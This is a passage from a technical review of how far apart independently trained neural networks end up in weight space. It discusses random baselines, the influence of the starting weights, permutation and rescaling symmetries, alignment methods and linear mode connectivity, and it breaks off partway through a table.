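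*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) computes a random baseline for internal representations. In the Pythia model with 70 million weights, the activity at a given point in the network is a list of 512 numbers. For each pair of models trained from different seeds, the paper finds the rotation that best converts one model's activity into the other's and tests whether it differs from a random rotation.

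A random rotation in n dimensions leaves each of the n axes nearly perpendicular to its original direction. Each axis has length 1, so it moves by a squared distance of about 2, and the total distance is about √(2n). This is the Gaussian argument applied to axes instead of weight vectors. In a toy network with n = 64, the predicted distance is 11.31, and the measured values for separately trained models were between 10.80 and 11.25. For the Pythia models, the predicted distance is 32, and a statistical test could not distinguish the measured rotations from random ones.

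The models' axes thus appear to be unrelated, but the models may still represent similar things. In the toy network, one model's activity accounted for over 96% of the variation in another's after the rotation. Weights that read from or write to these axes would look unrelated in two such models even if both carried out the same computation.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why training might not change these random axes. In many language models, rotating the internal axes and adjusting all the weights to match leaves the output unchanged. Such rotations therefore don't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in those directions. Under ideal conditions, each run would keep its initial orientation. They caution that this is harder to establish for Adam, a common training method that rescales the step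 for each weight separately.

### Distances that would be large anyway

*Low-rank adaptation* fine-tunes a network by adding an update to some of its weight matrices. Each update is the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries than the matrix they modify. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained fifteen such updates from different seeds to help a network predict brain activity. The overlap between updates was 0.026, and the distance between them was 1.396 times their length, close to the 1.414 expected of perpendicular vectors.

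The fifteen adapted networks made nearly the same predictions, although by distance alone they would seem to be unrelated solutions. The paper explains that A starts random and changes little during training, which makes the updates nearly perpendicular regardless of what they compute.

Raw distances between ordinary networks have a related problem. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models had independent starting weights. One version measures the distance between the models, then repeatedly reorders the hidden units of one model at random and measures the distance again. Because the reordered copies contain exactly the same weights and compute the same function, they are a well-matched baseline for distances, better in some respects than Gaussian vectors.

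Zhu and colleagues proved that if two models have independent starting weights and training treats all hidden units alike, the distance between the models behaves like a random pick from the distances between one model and copies of the other with reordered hidden units. This is true even if both models reached the same solution apart from the order of their units. A distance typical of those to the reordered copies is therefore evidence of independent starting weights, but not of many different minima.

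The researchers applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's language model Llama 2. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, for example because one model was fine-tuned from the other, and the tests identified all 69. Another version of the test matches up the hidden units before comparing the models. Its scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected by chance. However, these models differed in more than their seeds, so they are not repeated runs of the same training.

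### A claim of shared structure

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) seems to contradict the near-zero overlaps. It claims that networks with the same architecture often share a low-rank subspace within each layer, even when their starting weights and training data differ. A small set of directions would then account for most of the differences between networks. The evidence includes about 500 vision transformers (image-processing networks), 50 LLaMA3-8B language models, and about 500 low-rank adapters for the language model Mistral-7B.

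If the complete weight vectors varied equally along only 16 directions, overlaps between runs, measured after subtracting the average, would have a standard deviation of 0.25, and distances would vary by about 18%. Lipton's roughly equal distances and an overlap of 0.0004 would then both be surprising.

A layer's weights form a matrix, though, and the runs could share a subspace of the layer's inputs instead. For example, all 4,096 units in a layer could respond to the same 16 input directions in every run, but with strengths that are random in each run. The layer would then have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 independent strengths, and the overlap between two runs would typically be about 0.004. Runs can therefore share a lot of structure and still have nearly perpendicular weight vectors.

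The 500 adapters are also weaker evidence about independent runs than 500 separately trained networks would be, because they all modify the same pretrained model and so share a starting point.

### How far the evidence goes

The table lists the main measurements. A matched baseline is one scaled to the trained networks themselves.

| Study | Network | Runs or models | Result | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
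| Berg | 31 weights | 20 minima | 0.361 apart on average | Computed, but scaled to the allowed range |
| Gamst and Walker | 136 weights | 320,000 | Mostly 6 to 8 apart | Mentioned only |
| Lipton | 819,557 weights | 5 per condition | Roughly equidistant | None |
| *The distance between the weights of the neural network is meaningful* | Small image classifier | 1,000 | Evenly spread on a sphere in a map | None |
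| Fort and colleagues | Two image classifiers | Several | Overlaps near zero | None |
| Yu and Morozov | Four small networks | 48 per optimiser | No strongly preferred direction | None |
| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | About a billion weights | 2 | Overlap of 0.0004 | None |
| *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | Low-rank updates | 15 | Overlap of 0.026 | Mentioned only (√2) |
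| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 2 architecture | 21 | All 69 related pairs identified | Matched, using reordered copies |
| *Polymorphism Is Rotation* | 70 million weights | Several | Rotations look random | Matched, but for representations |

None of these studies compared the weight distances between repeated runs with a Gaussian baseline scaled layer by layer. The claim that trained networks are as far apart as random Gaussian vectors is therefore a reasonable extrapolation that none of them tested directly. The best numerical support comes from the widths of the distance distributions in the two smallest networks. Berg's distances have the width expected in 31 dimensions, and most of Gamst and Walker's fit 136 dimensions, although their closest pairs are closer than that predicts.

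The evidence against a few tight clusters is much stronger. Gamst and Walker's result is the strongest evidence here, because they had by far the largest sample and tried to remove equivalent copies before measuring distances. However, their network was tiny and in practice could not learn its task fully, so networks with ample capacity may behave differently.

Studies of large networks have compared too few runs to rule out dozens of clusters, and have reported distances too imprecisely to rule out loose ones. If runs of Lipton's classifier fell into groups whose members were 2% closer to one another than to runs in other groups, a full histogram of the distances would show two peaks separated by about 25 times their width, but a report of "roughly" equal distances would not reveal them.

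## Do the distances reflect the landscape or only the starting weights?

Independent runs start from random weight vectors that are far apart and nearly equidistant. If training moves each network only a short way, the final weights will look like random Gaussian vectors whatever the landscape is like, and the narrow peak in the histogram of distances will mostly reproduce the one from before training. Tang and colleagues compared the 160-million-weight Pythia language model with variants that had different starting weights. Before the first training step, the weights they examined already differed by about √2 times their own length, as perpendicular vectors of equal length do.

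### Splitting the distance into three parts

The displacement of a run is its final weight vector minus its starting one. If two runs have starting weights a₁ and a₂ and displacements u₁ and u₂, the squared distance between their final weights is

|a₁ − a₂|² + |u₁ − u₂|² + 2(a₁ − a₂)·(u₁ − u₂)

The first term depends only on the random starting weights, and the second depends on how differently the two runs moved. The third, the cross term, is close to zero if the displacements are unrelated to the starts, negative if training shrinks the starting weights, and positive if training enlarges them. For example, if training only shrank each run's starting vector from length 1 to 0.7, the three terms would be 2, 0.18 and −1.2, and the distance would fall from 1.41 to 0.99.

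In a network with a million weights and starting vectors of length 1, the starting distances are all close to 1.414, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Suppose training adds the same displacement, of length 0.3, to every run. The displacements cancel in the subtraction, so every distance stays the same. But the overlap rises from about 0 to 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, because the vectors now have a common part. A Gaussian baseline scaled to the trained weights would also reveal the common part, since it would predict distances of 1.476, about 4% more than the measured ones.

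Suppose instead that half the runs move by 0.3 in one direction and the other half by 0.3 in the opposite direction. Two runs from different halves then have displacements 0.6 apart, and the distance between their final weights is √2.36, or 1.536. This is about 9% more than the distance between two runs from the same half, and the difference is more than a hundred times the width of the peak.

If the two halves are displaced by only 0.05 in opposite directions, networks in different halves are √2.01 apart. That is only 0.25% more than the distance between networks in the same half, but the difference is 3.5 standard deviations, so a histogram of the distances would still show two peaks.

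| Displacements | Distances between final weights | Distances between displacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the same in every run | 1.414 | 0 |
| 0.3 in two opposite directions | 1.414 or 1.536 | 0 or 0.6 |
| 0.05 in two opposite directions | 1.4142 or 1.4177 | 0 or 0.1 |
| 0.3 in random directions | 1.476 | 0.424 |

Random starting weights therefore hide what all the runs have in common, but a few sizeable groups would still show up in the distances if the network is large and the runs in each group move in the same direction in weight space. They may not, because the same hidden unit can occupy a different position in each run.

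### When networks barely move

How far a network moves in training, relative to the size of its weights, depends partly on its width. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, weights of typical size 1, and an output equal to the sum of the units' contributions divided by √n, a small change to one weight changes the output by about 1/√n times as much. If every weight moves by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, roughly n changes of size 1/n add up to a change of about 1 in the output. The displacement has a length of about 1 and the weight vector a length of about √n, so the relative displacement is about 1/√n. A layer 100 times wider therefore has to move only a tenth as far relative to the length of its weight vector.

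Researchers call this regime lazy training. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (Jesus, Antunes and colleagues, 2020) summarises theoretical work that found the same 1/√n scaling for very wide networks. It also reports an objection that lazy training seems incompatible with neural networks' success on difficult tasks.

To make the effect visible, Jesus and colleagues stamped the letter "a" into the starting weights between two hidden layers by setting all the weights outside the letter's shape to zero. They then trained the networks with plain stochastic gradient descent to recognise 369 kinds of handwritten symbols. The letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data with 512 units in each hidden layer, but it disappeared with 256. However, the narrower network's loss also rose abruptly during training, so it did not find a good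 solution far from its start. They conjecture that stochastic gradient descent can find good minima only near its starting point.

If that is true of a network, we can learn almost nothing from its histogram of distances that we couldn't learn from the starting weights. But the short displacements are evidence about the landscape. If training succeeds from nearly every random start while moving the weights only a little, there must be good solutions close to nearly every start. They could be separate minima or parts of one vast region, but a few small clusters could not be close to so many starts.

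### When training erases the start

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives a formula for what remains of the starting weights. The final weights are the starting weights multiplied by a factor c, plus all the updates, each reduced by the decay that came after it. The factor c is the product over all steps of

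1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

where the learning rate sets the size of each step. With an average learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the starting weights shrink by 0.003% per step and take about 150,000 steps to reach 1% of their original size.

By this calculation, part of the starting weights remained at the end of training in a language model with 124 million weights. In OLMo-7B, which has about seven billion, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. The starting weights are older than those updates, so they had decayed at least as much. Distances between models trained like OLMo-7B therefore can't be a direct remnant of the starting weights.

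Weight decay shrinks the starting vector, but only the updates can change its direction. Rows of weights used only as padding in the Pythia models are an extreme example. In the three variants with different starting weights, Tang and colleagues compared each padding row after the first training step with the same row at the end of training, and found an overlap above 0.999999997. Comparing the directions of these rows in two runs therefore only compares their starting directions, however long training lasts.

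In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested which training methods remove the effect of the starting weights' scale. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from starting weights at 25 different scales. With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Larger starting weights also led to larger final weights. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the range of accuracies essentially unchanged, so longer training alone did not remove the effect of the starting scale.

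Adam and two related methods reduced the range of accuracies to between 4 and 5 percentage points and brought the final weights to similar lengths. Stochastic gradient descent with a higher learning rate and strong enough weight decay reduced the range to 0.3 points. In one setting with weaker decay, the accuracies still varied by 17.4 points, but five times as much decay reduced this to less than 1 point. Allowing for the falling learning rate, decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights to about 60% of their original size with the weaker decay and about 10% with the stronger decay.

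The earlier two-weight example, with output abx and loss (ab − 1)², shows how the start can determine the endpoint. Das and colleagues use nearly the same network and prove that a² − b² stays constant when training follows the gradient in very small steps. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) therefore ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), both with zero loss. Weight decay makes a² − b² shrink exponentially, so runs that would have ended all along the zero-loss curve instead slide along it into two tight groups, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Weight decay also changes the landscape slightly, because it favours small weights.

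Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the starting weights, and a training recipe that erases the scale may still preserve other traces of the start. Zhang and Goldstein trained four language models with 291 million weights each, one for every combination of two random seeds and two sets of training text. Models with the same seed had clearly similar embedding weights, which represent individual tokens, despite training on different text. Models with different seeds showed no substantial correlation in their weights, even when trained on the same text. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a language model's seed biases it toward certain tokens before training, and that this bias remains detectable throughout training.

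### Runs from the same start

When two runs share their starting weights, the first and third terms of the squared distance are zero. The distance between the runs is then the distance between their displacements, so any spread must come from training.

Lipton's five runs with reshuffled data still ended far apart and roughly equidistant. He also trained one network for ten passes through the data, until its training error was about 1%, and then continued training five copies of it with differently shuffled data. Those copies also ended far apart and roughly equidistant. Random starting weights can't be the only source of equidistance, because the runs in each experiment started from the same weights. But Lipton did not report whether runs from a shared start ended closer together than runs from different starts, which would show how much the starting weights contribute.

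An experiment in *The distance between the weights of the neural network is meaningful* suggests that the starting weights contribute a lot to the distances. Half of its 200 image classifiers started from one fixed set of weights and half from another. In a map of the weights, the trained networks lay near their own starting points. A histogram of the distances between networks could therefore have two peaks, one for the 9,900 pairs with the same start and one for the 10,000 pairs with different starts. The two clusters would then come from the choice of starting weights, not from two valleys in the landscape.

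The paper's thousand runs from separate random starts are also consistent with short displacements. The average radius of their map grew by 5%, as it would if each run moved in a random direction by about 0.3 times the length of its starting vector. However, a map in so few dimensions is only a rough guide to the true distances.

### How small a difference separates two runs?

Two runs that see the data in different orders get slightly different updates at every step, but a single tiny change at the start can also separate them. Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers with the same starting weights, data order and image alterations, and checked that undisturbed pairs ended up identical. Changing a single weight in one network at the start of training produced a large loss barrier between the two trained networks.

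This sensitivity fell quickly during training. The same small disturbances had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues applied them after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, disturbances had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to produce any barrier. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the initial sensitivity. The distance between the two networks also did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple model of chaos.

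In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar transition with disturbances of size 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16, another image classifier, a significant barrier appeared only if the disturbance came within the first 2,500 steps.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that each random start lies well inside the basin of one minimum. They also count somewhat against a small number of basins. If there were four equally likely basins and a disturbance effectively sent each network to one at random, about a quarter of the disturbed pairs would still end up in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues found that early disturbances reliably caused barriers, but they averaged only three runs per setting, so this argument can't rule out a few dozen basins.

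Language models can also become sensitive to small changes in their weights well after the start of training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps and disturbed its weights by a relative amount of 10⁻⁵ at different points. They then trained the original and each disturbed copy on identical batches of text. After 1,000 more steps, copies disturbed at step 2,000 differed from the original by about 0.4 times the length of the weight vector, and their most likely next token differed from the original's 27% of the time. Copies disturbed at step 4,000 differed by less than 0.015 times that length, and their most likely next token differed 1 to 1.5% of the time. In both cases, the average loss differed by at most 0.06.

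Training was most sensitive to disturbance at a different step in each of the three runs, which used different seeds. Disturbing the optimiser's running averages of past gradients had a similar effect to disturbing the weights. A network's weights at a given step therefore do not fully determine where it will end up, even if the remaining data are fixed.

A distance of 0.4, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.92, is large for such a small disturbance but far below the 1.41 expected of independent runs. The 2,000 steps of shared training left the two networks with most of their weights in common.

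### Splitting a run partway through training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked when the outcome of a training run becomes fixed. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random image alterations. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final networks, and counted the copies as linearly connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

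When the runs split at the very start of training, all but one of the standard networks tested had a large barrier, with error midway between the two copies' weights as high as for random guessing. The exception was a small digit classifier, whose error rose by less than one percentage point. When the copies trained together for a short period before splitting, they ended up linearly connected for every network.

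| Network | Shared training needed for linear connection | Distance between copies, relative to distance travelled in training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3% | More than half |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | More than half |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | About a quarter |
| Inception-v3 | 16% | About half |

The shared period ended well before the networks were fully trained. ResNet-20 still misclassified about 25% of test images at that point, compared with 8.3% at the end, and both it and VGG-16 were closer to their starting weights than to their final ones. Giving the copies a full-length training run after the split did not change the result for either network. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the effect with a deeper network and a harder set of images.

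Frankle and colleagues also found that the distance between the final copies fell steadily as they split the run later, with no sudden change when the copies became linearly connected. Lipton's five solutions were far apart, but he did not measure the loss between them, and Frankle and colleagues showed with a digit classifier that networks trained from one start on the same images can be linearly connected. Lipton's solutions may therefore have been distant points in one flat region.

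Training two networks separately to the same stage does not have the same effect as splitting copies from a single run. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared copies taken from two different runs at the same stage and then trained with the same data order. These copies were not linearly connected, and the most important directions in their weight matrices did not match. The architecture, the data and the stage of training were the same, so the difference must come from the earlier part of the two runs, including their starting weights.

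### Measurements that separate the two explanations

An experiment with fifty runs could use ten sets of starting weights, each with five data orders. This would give 100 pairs of runs with the same starting weights and 1,125 pairs with different ones. If both kinds of pair ended equally far apart, the starting weights would have no lasting effect on distance. If pairs with the same starting weights ended much closer together, much of the distance between the other pairs would come from their different starting weights, either directly or through the effect of those weights on later updates.

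Saving the weights throughout training would help to distinguish these two possibilities. At each saved step, one can calculate how much of the squared distance comes from the starting weights, how much from the displacements, and how much from the relation between them. If the histogram of distances looks Gaussian at every stage while the contribution from the starting weights shrinks to a small part of the total, that is much better evidence of scattered solutions than a histogram of final distances alone.

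Distances between displacements are also more sensitive to groups, because they exclude the distances between the random starts. In the example with displacements of 0.05, the final distances were 1.4142 and 1.4177, whereas the distances between displacements were 0 and 0.1. With weight decay, one should subtract the shrunken starting weights instead of the original ones. Otherwise each displacement includes part of its own random start with the sign reversed, which makes the displacements look more scattered than the updates are. Runs from different starts also need alignment before their displacements can be compared.

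Even displacements can contain randomness largely unrelated to the landscape, as the low-rank updates for predicting brain activity did. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a similar result for updates to a pretrained language model. Training with two different losses and the same seed gave updates with an overlap of 0.996, but training with the same loss and two different seeds gave an overlap of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The loss barely rose between the two models trained with different seeds, and their main output directions agreed almost perfectly.

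A simpler check uses the slight differences among the starting distances. If the starting weights still largely determine the distances, pairs that began slightly closer than average should also end slightly closer. If the starting weights are Gaussian and the displacements are independent and Gaussian, each with the same variance for every weight, the correlation between the starting and final squared distances equals the starting weights' share of the final variance. With starting vectors of length 1 and displacements of length 0.3, the correlation would be 1/1.09, or about 0.92. The ten PolyPythias runs at each model size give 45 pairs, enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from zero.

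## How much of the distance is only a relabelling of hidden units?

Two runs can learn exactly the same hidden units and still end far apart in weight space, because the units may be in a different order. The random initialization, which differs between runs, largely determines which unit takes which role.

### One solution, many weight vectors

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU), and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight. The output is the sum of the two units' results. If the first unit has weights 1 and 2 and the second has weights −3 and 0.5, the weight vector is (1, −3, 2, 0.5), with the incoming weights listed first. Swapping the units gives (−3, 1, 0.5, 2), which computes the same function. Both vectors have length 3.8, and the distance between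 them is 6.0.

The network halfway between them, (−1, −1, 1.25, 1.25), computes a different function. For x = 1, the two original networks output 2 and the halfway network outputs 0. The straight line between two copies of the same solution can therefore cross a high barrier.

A layer of N units has N! possible orders. A network with K such layers has (N!)^K equivalent weight vectors, or fewer if some units are identical. Gamst and Walker's toy network, with five hidden layers of five units, has 120⁵ of them, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units has about 10²³³³.

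Reordering the hidden units of a single minimum can produce copies that are almost as far apart as random Gaussian vectors. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N units whose weights are unrelated to one another. A random reordering leaves one unit in place on average, so the squared distance between two copies, each a weight vector of length L, averages 2L²(1 − 1/N). With 512 units, two copies are typically 1.413 times their length apart, compared with 1.414 for perpendicular vectors, and the distances vary only slightly more than those between Gaussian vectors.

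Even a huge number of runs might not reveal that the solutions are copies of one minimum with the hidden units reordered. If all 320,000 of Gamst and Walker's runs had ended at such copies, with every order equally likely, only about two pairs of runs would have had their units in the same order.

A single narrow peak in a histogram of raw distances is evidence against a few groups of nearby weight vectors, but the runs could still have reached a few distinct solutions with the hidden units ordered differently each time. To test for this, researchers must first align the hidden units across runs.

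### Rescaling and other symmetries

ReLU networks also have the rescaling symmetry that Gamst and Walker removed. A hidden unit's incoming weights can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the network's output, as long as its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. Each solution therefore belongs to a continuous surface of equivalent weight vectors, with one dimension per hidden unit.

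Weight decay limits this freedom to rescale by pulling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights towards equal length, as in the two-weight example. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) leave rescaling out of their analysis in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* for a similar reason. They argue that stochastic gradient descent tends towards balanced weights but is no more likely to reach one ordering of the units than another.

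Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have more continuous symmetries. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, mention two kinds of symmetry in the attention mechanism, which lets a model combine information from different positions in a text. The first is that the attention heads, the parallel units that combine this information, can be reordered. The second is continuous and arises because each head compares positions by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every dot product unchanged. If the queries have 64 components, a head's weights can move in 64 × 64 = 4,096 directions without changing its output, as long as nothing else in the design acts on the queries and keys separately.

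Mixture-of-experts models contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each input. Reordering the experts along with their gate weights leaves the model's output unchanged, as does reordering the hidden units within an expert. Adding the same amount to every expert's score also has no effect, because the gate uses only the differences between scores. Tran and colleagues proved that, when the gate combines all the experts, reordering the experts and shifting their scores are the only symmetries besides those inside the experts, except at some special weight settings. They proved a similar result for gates that select two or more experts.

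### Lining up two networks

The simplest form of alignment puts every network's hidden units into a standard order, as Gamst and Walker did when they sorted units by the size of their weights. Sorting makes exact copies identical, but it can misalign near-copies. If two units have sizes 1.00 and 1.01 in one run and their counterparts have sizes 1.01 and 1.00 in another, sorting pairs each unit with the wrong counterpart. Distances after sorting can therefore be larger than they would be under the best possible order.

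Matching by weights compares two networks directly. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, describe a version for ReLU networks.

1. Rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate.
2. In the first hidden layer, compute the overlap between every unit of one network and every unit of the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap. Standard algorithms solve this without trying all N! orders.
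4. Reorder the second network's units to fit the pairing, and carry the change through to the next layer's weights.
5. Repeat for each later hidden layer.

If one network is a reordered copy of the other, this procedure almost always recovers the match exactly. For two different networks, it may not find the order that minimizes the total distance. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that finding that order is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

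Matching by activations compares how units respond to the same examples. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) record each unit's activity on these examples, then pair units across the two networks, layer by layer, so that their recorded activity is as similar as possible. Sharma and colleagues found matching by activations generally more robust than matching by weights, although neither method was always better.

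### Random vectors also move closer

Alignment picks the best of a huge number of orderings of the hidden units, so it also brings unrelated networks closer together. Suppose two layers each have 512 units, and each unit has 784 random incoming weights, one for each pixel of a small image. The overlap between a unit in one layer and one in the other has a standard deviation of 1/28, or about 0.036. Since each unit has hundreds of possible partners, the best pairing has an average overlap of about 0.1.

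The two layers as a whole then also have an overlap of about 0.1. That is more than 60 times the standard deviation of 0.0016 expected without alignment, and it makes the layers 5% closer. The effect is stronger in small networks. Two random layers of five units with ten weights each would have an overlap of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 after alignment.

A fair Gaussian baseline must therefore be rescaled and matched in the same way as the trained networks. If the method matches activations, the random networks must also process the same examples. Freshly initialized networks would work well as this baseline.

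Matching every run to one reference network is convenient, but it makes the runs look more alike than they are. If matching gives each random layer an overlap of 0.1 with the reference, two such layers have an overlap of about 0.01 with each other. Matching half the runs to one reference and half to another would then produce two artificial groups. Runs would be only 0.5% closer to others in their group than to those in the other group, but in this example that difference is more than four times the width of the Gaussian peak. Aligning each pair separately avoids this problem.

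Pairwise alignment and a matched baseline make the histogram useful for identifying distinct solutions. A single peak well below the baseline would mean that the runs share many features but are not copies.

### The conjecture that all solutions share a region

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, in wide enough networks, reordering the hidden units would bring most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent into one basin, with no barrier on the straight line between any two of them.

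They first measured barriers without reordering hidden units, using five pairs of networks for each setting. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the barrier was 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.49 for CIFAR-10. With the much deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 barrier was 0.90, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Adding layers raised the barrier. Widening a shallow network raised it at first and then lowered it, with the peak near the size needed to fit the training data.

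Most of Entezari and colleagues' evidence for the conjecture is indirect, because nobody can search every ordering of the hidden units. They randomly shuffled the units of a single trained network and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, these barriers resembled those between independent runs. This would happen if independent runs found copies of the same solution, but there could be other explanations. In deep networks, for example, the barriers between independent runs are already so high that networks partway between them do no better than random guessing, so the barriers between unrelated solutions might look the same. They also proved a version of the conjecture, but only for untrained networks with one very wide hidden layer.

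### Direct tests

Benzing and colleagues tested the conjecture by aligning the activations of independently trained networks. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, alignment removed the barrier if the layers were wide enough and only reduced it if they were narrower. In most of the convolutional networks they tried, including wide ones, a notable barrier remained, and it was larger at higher learning rates.

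Some of the shared structure was present before training. Benzing and colleagues took the hidden-unit order they had found for two trained, fully connected networks and applied it to the same networks' starting weights. Averaging the two reordered sets of starting weights gave a network that classified images significantly better than chance. This did not work in convolutional networks.

Ordinary convolutional networks have had to be made much wider for alignment to reduce the barrier between them enough. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width, and VGG-16 four times, when aligned as in *Git Re-Basin* (2023), which introduced several widely used matching algorithms. A ResNet-20 that wide has about a thousand times as many weights as the standard one, since the number of weights grows roughly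 with the square of the width. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that barriers between ResNet-20 networks remain large after alignment at the usual width and at twice that width.

Part of the barrier comes from weakened signals in the averaged network, not from a mismatch between the solutions. If two paired units have activities with equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, the average of their activities has only 70% of that variance. If every layer reduced the variance by the same factor, only about 3% would remain after ten layers. A method called *REPAIR* (2022) corrects this collapse by rescaling the activity inside the averaged network. Kiss and colleagues credit it with extending *Git Re-Basin*'s results, which had relied on layer normalisation, to networks with batch normalisation or none. (Layer normalisation rescales the activity in a layer separately for each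 example, whereas batch normalisation uses averages over many examples.)

Results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 vary. Sharma and colleagues used layer normalisation and found that alignment lowered the error barrier from about 70% to 3–8%. Pittorino and colleagues used batch normalisation and found that training error still rose to about 20% between aligned networks, even though their training method was designed to find flat solutions, whose error changes little when the weights are disturbed.

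A barrier can remain after alignment even when a suitable order of the hidden units exists, because the search can miss it. Sharma and colleagues found that matching by weights failed for networks in about the first 80 of 150 passes through the data, yet an order computed at the end of training worked for those same early networks.

Evidence for transformers is more recent. Kiss and colleagues credit *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) with the first linear connections between transformers. That paper used a broader set of symmetries than reordering alone. Tran and colleagues replaced parts of some transformer layers with mixtures of experts. They matched the experts first, then the hidden units within each pair of experts. In small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average loss barrier to between 4 and 11% of its unaligned value. However,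 they trained only the experts and the gate from different seeds, so these networks had much more in common than fully independent runs.

### Nearly interchangeable units

If trained networks differed only in the order of their hidden units, networks whose units are not interchangeable should need no alignment. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* by fixing a random selection of each unit's incoming weights and training the rest. The selection differed between units but was the same in every run, so swapping two units would generally change the function.

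When the fixed weights were all zero, the barrier between unaligned runs stayed high, and alignment reduced it about as well as in ordinary networks. Bürgin and colleagues explain that a unit that cannot receive one input can often get the same information from correlated inputs. On real data, the units therefore remain nearly interchangeable. When the fixed weights had large random values, fully connected networks became linearly connected without alignment, and residual networks did so to some extent.

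The variety of the data also mattered. In one experiment with artificial data and large fixed weights, accuracy halfway between two runs fell by 46 percentage points when the data varied along only 2 directions, by 16 points with 8 directions, and by 6 with 32. The figure (N!)^K counts only exact copies. Near-copies can be numerous even in a network with no exact copies, and they also make the number of separate solutions look larger.

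### Distances after removing the symmetries

Pittorino and colleagues measured the distances between solutions for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units, using raw weight vectors and versions that they had aligned, rescaled or both. After both steps, flat solutions were consistently closer to one another than sharp ones were, sharp solutions being those whose error rises quickly when the weights are disturbed. The paths between flat solutions also had the lowest barriers.

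These distances do not show whether the networks were near-copies of each other. The plot comparing the different versions includes no aligned random vectors, so it cannot show how much of any reduction in distance would also have occurred for unrelated networks. The networks also came from three training methods, chosen to produce solutions of different flatness, so differences between the groups reflect the choice of method as well as the loss landscape.

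The same paper gives clearer figures for networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1. Distance here is the fraction of weights that differ, which is about one half for two unrelated vectors. In networks with a single hidden layer, trained on artificial data, solutions still differed in more than a third of their weights after Pittorino and colleagues removed the symmetries. Adding more weights increased the distances between solutions but lowered the barriers between them, eventually to zero.

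### Why linear connection does not mean small distance

Even a substantial overlap (cosine similarity) between two aligned weight vectors shortens the distance between them only a little. If the vectors have equal length, an overlap of 0.3 makes them 16% closer than perpendicular ones, and halving the distance takes an overlap of 0.75. The loss can stay low along a line of any length, so two networks with no barrier between them can be any distance apart.

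Ito, Yamada and colleagues found linear connections between independently trained networks without alignment by making the networks very wide. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at the midpoint between two networks.

| Network | Width, relative to standard | Data | Without alignment | After matching by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16 times | Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
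| Fully connected | 16 times | Clothing images | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 16 times | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 32 times | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

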